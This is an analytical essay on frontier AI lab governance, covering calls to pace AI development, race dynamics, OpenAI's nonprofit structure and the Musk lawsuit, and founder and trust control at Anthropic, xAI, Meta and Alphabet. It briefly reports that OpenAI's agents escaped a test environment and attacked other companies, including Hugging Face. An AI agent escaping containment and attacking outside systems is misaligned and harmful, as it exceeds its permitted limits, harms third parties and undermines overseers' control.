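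The next month, employees of several labs, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28 and had more than 1,200 signatures by the following day, including those of senior executives, according to Nolan (2026). Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

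In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the signatories asked for mechanisms that could coordinate a slowdown later, not for anyone to slow down yet. An executive who meant to keep racing in the meantime therefore gave up little by signing. Signing also made sense for anyone who thought a slowdown might become urgent, since tools for checking a rival's training runs would take time to build.

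The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Altman paused some of OpenAI's training in response and told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do.

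In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in September by calling for slower improvement now. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom", and that Anthropic's strategy of making labs compete on safety was no longer enough by itself. He proposed three steps, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* First, labs would admit embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would then agree limits on the rate of progress, with a waiver from antitrust law. Finally, governments would try to coordinate with China, beginning with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and possibly ending with a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

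Amodei needs the waiver because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less. Felstead argues that fear of an investigation can deter labs from cooperating on safety even when doing so would be lawful and useful. Labs could share test results and near-miss reports, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause looks the most legally risky of these, because the labs would be agreeing to restrict their output. Felstead proposes legal safe harbours and clearer guidance from regulators, and Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024.

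Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it doesn't stop a lab from slowing down alone or Congress from imposing the same limit on every lab. Amodei prefers the latter. He wrote that regulation would be the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*).

The labs were asking government for help with a slowdown, but some lawmakers wanted the labs to arrange one themselves. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. They thought coordinated initiatives of this kind were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

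### An admission or an act of good faith?

Critics can treat all this as an admission. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to end badly, and concludes that the public should take Amodei just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. Memorandum calls Anthropic's reasoning for version 3.0 coherent, but says every participant in every arms race has used the same logic to explain why it could not stop.

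On a sympathetic reading, an honest lab would ask for a rule if the race model were roughly right. In the worked example, a leader that acted alone would lose the race, while a binding rule would help both teams. On this reading, a lab is not hypocritical for continuing to race while it asks for a rule.

Amodei's request for regulation is weaker evidence of good character than it looks, because the leader gains most from the rule. In the example with *e* = 0.5, requiring full safety from everyone raises the leader's payoff by 0.6 and the follower's by 0.3, and guarantees that the leader wins. The American Conservative similarly argues that pacing would create a cartel of established labs and burden newcomers with costs that only rich companies could meet. But a rule that benefits Anthropic could also make everyone safer. The complaint is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write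 the rule, and to make its costs depend on how dangerous a model is, so that small developers with less dangerous models avoid most of them.

It is also too strong to say that the labs "cannot" slow down. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow its own work but can't slow the others. A lab that slowed down alone might lose its place at the frontier, and the labs judge that loss too great to accept. They may be right, but the people judging how much that place is worth are the ones who would lose it.

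A lab's good faith is easier to believe when it makes a sacrifice that doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Embedded evaluators are one such step. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest another, which is for a lab to publish the names of the people with authority to stop a system, along with how long it takes to build its models and how long it takes to check them. This would reveal little about capability and would not require the lab to slow down, so the lab could not blame its rivals if it refused.

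In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and wrote that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The record on competition is strong evidence for outside rules that require it. Whether or not the labs' leaders are sincere, they have said that they will not slow down alone, and Anthropic has rewritten its main safety pledge accordingly. This is much weaker evidence for taking the work away from private companies, because a rule that bound every lab would remove the reason they give for racing.

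### Governments race too

Replacing the labs with government projects might only change who is racing. After Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump rejected a slowdown and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

The race model gives a rough idea of what nationalisation would change. Merging several American labs into one project would reduce the number of teams, which Armstrong and colleagues generally recommend, and might widen the lead over the next competitor. But governments that expect military domination if a rival wins may have higher enmity than companies that expect to lose customers. If enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, the merged project would need twice the lead to keep the chance of disaster at 60%.

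The New Indian Express describes a newer model of a race between two states, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its results depend on the capability gap, the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. In one outcome, both sides would like to pause but neither trusts the other. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to catch it, which is what Amodei fears from China. His answer is to restrict China's access to chips. But in the model, the laggard stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not have that effect. This is a reason to share evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing, which Amodei mentions only briefly.

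Any agreement would also need verification. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered only nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors on site could see more. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety startup and supports a temporary global pause, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on international policy.

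Part of the race is domestic. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and Congress could slow both without a treaty. How far it could slow them would depend on how much of its lead over China the United States would give up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the country cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei has not shown how a modest lead in models would become military domination. If it would not, the United States could accept a longer slowdown than Amodei allows.

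## What happened to nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders tried to protect their lab from commercial pressure by putting a nonprofit in charge of it, which is why Toner and McCauley treated OpenAI as the best case for self-governance. The nonprofit has kept the legal right to control the company through two changes of structure. Its board has used that right to dismiss the chief executive once, and he was back within five days.

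### From charity to capped profit

In December 2015 a group that included Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set up OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab. Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, according to Murray and Andhov's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026). The nonprofit's board could stop any project it considered harmful. If the board abandoned the mission, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, could go to court. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

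In those years nobody had much reason to intervene, and the lab's main problem was money. Musk contributed $38 million. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of the lab, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, and he left the board that year, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

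OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 that capped investors' profits. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $1 billion could take out $100 billion before reaching the cap, so the cap did little to reduce the pressure to grow. Microsoft began with $1 billion and eventually invested more than $13 billion.

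The board had as much legal power as before. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* points out that the same directors governed both the nonprofit and the subsidiary, and that no investor had a seat. The directors could still dismiss the chief executive or block a product. But the lab could no longer pay for its work without investors, and Murray and Andhov think the subsidiary became the real decision-maker.

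Defenders reply that a pure nonprofit could never have paid for frontier research. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that the cost of large models probably convinced the founders that no foundation could donate enough. Consistent with this, Microsoft alone invested over 13 times what all the founding backers had pledged. But a charity with $1 billion could still have studied safety or built smaller models. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, whoever builds it, and its charter allowed for another project building it first. OpenAI needed investors to stay at the frontier, but its mission did not strictly require it to stay there.

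OpenAI also had other ways of raising money. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of the Robert Bosch Foundation, which is funded by dividends from the Bosch group while a separate trust holds the voting rights. OpenAI instead had one small board run a charity and supervise a fast-growing company for investors who had no vote.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his candour. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Altman returned, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

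No court, regulator or shareholder vote overruled the directors. They had every legal right to refuse, but refusing would have left them in charge of a company with hardly any staff. Most of the researchers would have continued the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could overrule them. If the board gave in, OpenAI would at least remain under a nonprofit, even if the directors did not trust its chief executive. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer that. The staff's threat to leave therefore worked even on directors who had no financial interest in the outcome.

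The threat was believable because Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and could afford to employ the whole company. The board could not replace either the staff or the money.

This board was also unusually weak. It had lost three members without replacing them, it had little experience with a partner like Microsoft, and its three founders had fallen out with one another. INSEAD Knowledge concludes that the board's designers set it up to fail. A better-prepared board might have lined up a successor, explained its reasons to staff and spoken to Microsoft first, so the episode does not prove that every mission-bound board would lose. But that preparation would have meant winning over people whose interests the board might later have to override. INSEAD Knowledge doubts that any six people could decide for all humanity how fast such a powerful technology should develop, and would leave the question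 to industry bodies, governments or international organisations.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had formed a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share.

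OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, and Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do. Moving researchers into other groups can be sensible, because safety work may have more influence when it happens close to the models, but it does not explain what happened to the 20%. That commitment was voluntary, and OpenAI published no accounts that would have let outsiders check whether it was kept.

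More departures and closures followed. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure, lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that the directors' attempt to make OpenAI safer seemed to have made it less safe, because the board members and leading researchers most worried about safety had gone. The timing fits his explanation, but the failed dismissal cannot be the only cause of the departures, because the employees who founded Anthropic left well before it.

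### The plan to remove the nonprofit

OpenAI next proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority over the plan because he supervises charitable assets held in his state. A coalition called Not For Private Gain urged both to block the restructuring. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, was one of the coalition's organisers, according to *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era*.

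OpenAI changed its plans under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, who had the legal power to stop the company. It announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control of a new public benefit corporation. Jennings and Bonta negotiated for several more months, and in October both agreed not to object. The critics had wanted them to block the restructuring.

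California had an economic interest in OpenAI, the company Bonta was supervising, and this may be one reason the state settled. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta's agreement with OpenAI, credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. Its first condition is that the company and the nonprofit keep their headquarters in California. This does not show that Bonta traded safety for jobs.

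### What the foundation can do

After the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, while Microsoft held 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, so selling more ordinary shares to the public would not by itself end its control. The restructuring also abolished the cap on investors' profits.

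The attorneys general also secured these conditions:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board can halt a release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. Within a year, a second foundation director must also serve only on the foundation's board.
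- The foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. The rule would legally bar OpenAI's directors from rejecting the $100 billion precaution in the earlier worked example on the basis of its cost to the owners.

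Defenders can point to evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice without meeting resistance, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, although nobody has published which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. The testimony weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when the deal was announced that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business.

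In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board and to the committee. He had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), he wrote on joining that rapid progress carried a significant near-term risk of catastrophic loss of control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The board probably would not have chosen him if it had wanted only loyal members.

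The other directors are less independent. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors, all except Christiano and Kolter, also sit on the company's board. The two members appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI.

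The foundation's wealth also creates a conflict of interest. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports that a tax filing valued the foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $140.2 billion of equity in the company. If halting a release cut the company's value by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion that it could have spent on disease research or other good causes, so even directors who own no shares might hesitate to halt one.

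Overseeing the company also takes staff. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. His account is hard to reconcile with the attorneys general's conditions, which give the nonprofit the final say on releases.

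It is also unclear how far the committee's authority extends before a release. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's safety and security decisions, but OpenAI has not published the contract or said which decisions the right covers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, a kind of danger that a committee reviewing only finished models would miss. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures that led to the attack.

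The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises. Their right to advance notice gives them time to object but no automatic veto. The foundation's board can give up its Class N shares, so the nonprofit's control still depends on directors, most of whom also serve the company.

### Musk's lawsuit

In a lawsuit filed in 2024, Musk asked a court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

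OpenAI answered that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk knew this and sued because he could not control the company, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk also had a commercial reason to sue, since he had founded a competitor, xAI. That does not make his account of OpenAI's history false, and Brockman disclosed at the trial that his own stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

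On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and the jurors found that any harm to him had come earlier. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. Neither she nor the jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

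Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact on substantial evidence. In July, International Business Times still reported only that Musk had vowed to appeal. By then, xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a separate case about alleged theft of data centre secrets.

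Murray and Andhov think the verdict shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose. A donor may sue too late or, like Musk, have interests of his own. This leaves most of the enforcement to the attorneys general. Bonta's office is already investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

### Ben & Jerry's and the next share sale

According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), OpenAI's structure has one close precedent. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let a self-perpetuating group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission, even against Unilever's wishes. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost $20 to $26 billion in market value over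 the next few months, Gioino reports, though other factors may also have contributed to the fall. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel. It later spun off its whole ice-cream business.

Fried and Reiter argue that "mission guardians" of this kind can hurt investors and bring about what they were trying to prevent. Fried sees the same pattern in 2023, when the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and Altman kept his job. Fried told Fortune that the 2025 restructuring did not solve the problem, because the foundation's directors are about as free to override investors as their predecessors were. He does not expect them to do anything drastic soon, but thinks their successors might.

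He worries that the foundation might one day try to stop the company, while the critics fear that it will be too timid to do so. The two concerns are compatible, since directors can have enough legal power to start a fight but too little practical power to win it. Critics and investors also weigh the costs differently. A $26 billion loss is a disaster for shareholders in an ice-cream dispute, but it would be a small price for preventing a catastrophe that cost trillions. The precedent is better evidence of whether guardians succeed than of whether a company should have them.

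Both cases suggest a general reason why mission structures weaken. Guardians can refuse permission, but they cannot supply the staff, customers or money a company needs, and the people who do can ask for changes in return. Each concession then becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. Fried says that after the original choice of a nonprofit, nobody picked OpenAI's structure because it was the best one available, and the company did the best it could within its existing constraints. The attorneys general were able to interrupt this process in 2025 because their power came from the law and did not depend on investors or employees.

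A company can avoid such fights by letting investors remove the guardians, as a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can. Fried thinks this makes guardians more cautious and the arrangement more workable. It also makes the guardians weakest when a safety measure would cost investors the most.

OpenAI will face the next negotiation when it sells shares to the public. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that Altman said in September 2026 that the sale had been delayed until 2027 and called the present an "ill-advised moment to go public". In June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, had reported a different motive, that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. If the foundation's powers make a good price hard to get, Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change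 the 2025 agreement. The company cannot weaken the Class N rights without the foundation's consent, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

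## Founders, controlling shareholders and who can overrule them

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but not the practical power. At several other frontier labs, even the board's legal position is weak, because the founders control the votes that elect the directors.

In an ordinary company, each share carries one vote. The shareholders elect the board, and the board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Founders can keep control by holding super-voting shares, which carry more votes than the shares they sell to the public. Suppose a founder keeps 100 shares with ten votes each, and the public buys the other 900 with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%. With ten-vote shares, a founder can outvote everyone else by owning just over one-eleventh of the company.

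Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" when one person or group holds more than half of the votes for its directors. A controlled company can skip some of the rules meant to keep boards independent, including the rule that independent directors must choose the board candidates.

Founder control has become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies going public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. He also found that technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Investors may therefore have benefited from founder control, but share prices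 are weak evidence of its effect on people outside the company.

### Who can remove the chief executive

Musk is the chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Class B holders elect a majority of the board. The May filing left his share of the votes blank, but press reports put it at 82 to 85%. He could replace directors who tried to dismiss him.

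Shareholders who think that directors are damaging a company can normally bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3%, for bringing such a suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would cost $30 billion, so very few shareholders could sue if the company set the minimum at 3%. Even without a minimum, derivative suits are a poor safety check because they exist to recover the company's losses, and members of the public who own no shares cannot bring them.

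Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta through ten-vote shares, so he can also choose the board that supervises him. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of the votes, but they gave up their executive posts in 2019. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, therefore answers to them, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg have no comparable boss. DeepMind has no separate shareholders who could defend a safety decision against its parent company.

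| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can reverse a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | The board, but Musk elects its majority | Musk |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg can elect all of it | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin, if they vote together | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | Alphabet's management or board |
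| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, by majority among themselves | The board, whose majority a trust elects | Management or the board; the trust only by changing directors |

### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement of the four. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, owns a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts that majority at four of the seven seats, one of which needs an additional approval. Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote.

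The seven co-founders control that general vote through a company called Founder LLC. It owns one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote however many other shares exist. Ten-vote shares lack this protection. If the 1,000-share company sold another 500 ordinary shares, its founder would go from 53% of the vote to 42%.

The Class F share also separates control from wealth. According to figures in Financial Express, the co-founders together hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, counting some options, which is roughly a tenth of the company. If they keep their promise to give away 80% of their holdings, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still cast 50.1% of the votes. The remaining fifth of one founder's stake would have been worth about $4 billion at the offer price.

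Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can usually direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* adds that some decisions require a higher threshold, and that if no majority forms, the share generally splits the way the public's votes do. Dario Amodei therefore has much less formal power than Musk. But the other six are not very independent of him, because one is his sister and the group has stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020.

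The board could dismiss Amodei, but the trust could not do so directly. A spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President" (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds the same limit in the 2026 prospectus. The trust would have to appoint directors willing to dismiss him, and its four directors would outnumber the three the founders can elect. But one of the trust's four seats needs extra approval, and if a dispute left it empty, each side would have three.

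Stopping a model's release would involve the same steps, which could take too long if the release was days away. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, can halt a release itself. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members are the chief executive of Novartis, Vas Narasimhan, and a former White House official, Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

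The trust also has to recognise when it should act. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined OpenAI's foundation, was a trustee in 2023. Thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The current trustees may judge conflicts of interest very well, but they would probably rely on Anthropic's own staff to explain a technical danger.

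Only the trust's sitting members choose new trustees, by majority vote, and they can renew their own one-year terms without limit. They must give notice to the board's nominating committee, which can include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, because Anthropic is a controlled company. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it lets management object before a critic joins.

### Who can overrule the trust

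Before Anthropic went public, a supermajority of investors could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers who described the design called this "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quoted them and expressed doubt that the trust could do anything most stockholders disliked.

Outsiders had trouble working out the old rules. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post examining the company's charter, found that the Class T share would exist until the trust itself chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers before then. The post said this reading "seems crazy" because it appeared to contradict the public account of a stockholder failsafe.

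The public listing brought new terms, and Libnanews reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. Anthropic summarises the trust's powers on the cover of its prospectus but does not say there who can change them or by what majority. The required majority matters because the founders start with 50.1% of the general vote, so outside investors could not reach even half without them. If the rule required two-thirds of general votes, for example, the founders would need only a third of everyone else's.

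Employees may hold the other votes the founders need. Anthropic will issue Class E shares to employees other than the co-founders. These shares will carry votes only on certain matters and no claim on profits. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employees to cast tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Thezvi reads the October filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

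If that is right, Anthropic has given its staff a legal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023. Anthropic's employees could side with the founders in a vote instead of threatening to resign en masse, which makes a sudden collapse less likely. But the trust could then lose a dispute in which the founders and staff were both wrong, which is when an outside check would be most useful. Employees' votes might also protect the trust, since those who were more worried than the founders could refuse to support an attack on it.

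Anthropic gives different reasons for the two halves of its structure, the trust and the founders' control. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says the trust is meant to give directors the right incentives when the company's decisions could have consequences far beyond it. The company says its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. These reasons are compatible if each half protects against a failure of the other, with the founders resisting investors who care only about profit and the trust resisting founders who lose their judgement. But the trust offers much less protection against the founders if they can persuade employees to override it.

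The founders' control starts to lapse once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Public shareholders would then control the general vote, and The Standard reports that directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which slow a hostile takeover. The trust's share does not expire, so on thezvi's reading the trust would end up running the company.

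### A shield for any decision

Founder control could make it easier for a lab to pay for safety. In the earlier example, a $100 billion precaution would save society $200 billion but save the owners only $10 billion. At a company with one vote per share, investors could elect directors who promised to cancel the precaution. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot do that, and the company has warned them that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose.

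Anthropic has also denied a vote on general matters to its largest business partners, Amazon and Google, which hold Class N shares without that right. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, before counting the underwriters' extra shares. Both still have influence as suppliers of computing power. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts include rights over financing and unpaid rent, though this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

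The same protection would apply to a reckless decision. Meta shows how a controlling founder can ignore a warning. For years the company pushed back against shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, The Straits Times reports, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The shareholders could not win a vote that Zuckerberg, the controlling founder, opposed. Without his control, shareholders might still have ignored the warning because Meta's products were very profitable, but they could have acted on it once the costs became clear.

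For the public, the value of founder control depends on whether the founders are more careful than the investors they hold off. The law cannot ensure that they are, and a founder may become less cautious with success or come to see the company's survival as the mission. Anthropic requires four of its seven founders to agree, which reduces its dependence on any one person, while xAI's safety depends heavily on Musk.

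Founder control also protects a lab only against pressure from shareholders. Anthropic cited competition from other labs when it dropped its promise to pause, and no voting structure stops customers from leaving for a better model or makes a rival slow down. Founder control is most useful when a safety measure, such as stronger security, is expensive but would not make the lab lose its place at the frontier. In a close race, even founders who cannot lose a vote may feel they have no choice but to keep pace.

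### Consent

The share structures described above determine who speaks for a company's owners. Most people who would suffer in a catastrophe are not owners, so giving every share an equal vote would not help them. Torres and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström object that the labs are gambling with everyone's lives without asking. They argue that billions of people put at risk of death have a claim to a say in the decision, even if the company is careful and has calculated the odds correctly.

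Rosenbacke and colleagues find no institution that can compel a lab to stop. This is close to right, but there are exceptions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can take OpenAI to court if it breaks its agreements with them, and a court can order a company to stop breaking an existing law. But these powers apply only when a lab has broken an agreement or a law, and a lab that lawfully trains a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster may not have done either.

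Defenders reply that governments also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. A president can order a nuclear strike that would kill foreigners who could not vote in his election. Governments license power stations and chemical plants near people who opposed them, and no child or future person has consented to any of this. Requiring everyone's agreement would make most industry impossible. It would also forbid delaying AI development, because a patient who might have been cured by a faster lab did not agree to wait.

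This reply defeats the demand for individual consent, but critics can still make the weaker demand that people who take risks on behalf of others answer to them through some procedure that can correct a bad decision. An elected government meets this standard imperfectly for its own adult citizens and barely for foreigners. A lab that answers to its founders does not meet it for anyone outside the company. Pointing out that governments also fall short therefore does little to show that a lab's authority is legitimate.

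A defender might say that elected governments know what the labs are doing and have chosen to allow it. This gives the labs some authority, since Congress could pass a ban. But the lack of a ban is weak evidence of approval when lawmakers disagree about the danger and depend on the labs to describe it. A law that set an acceptable level of risk after public debate would give the labs much better authority.

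Prior approval matters more for catastrophic risks than in ordinary politics, because voters can punish a government for a bad road and get a better one, but no election can reverse an extinction. A licence granted in advance, with conditions that an outside body can enforce, therefore answers the consent argument better than a promise to accept responsibility afterwards.

A legislature could grant that licence to a private lab, so the consent argument supports binding rules more than public ownership or a ban. It also suggests a need for some international agreement, since foreigners would have no vote on an American licence. Someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky and Soares could still argue that no legislature has the right to accept such a risk for everyone.

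### Could a company outmatch a state?

Licences and courts work only while the state is stronger than the company, as it clearly is at present. Anthropic's share offering and the private sale alongside it together raised nearly $120 billion, more than most countries spend on their armed forces in a year, but money does not give a company an army or a police force. A government can cut off the electricity to a data centre on its territory, block chip imports or arrest the company's executives. Comparing a company's market value with a country's national income exaggerates corporate power, because it sets the price of the whole company against a single year of the country's output.

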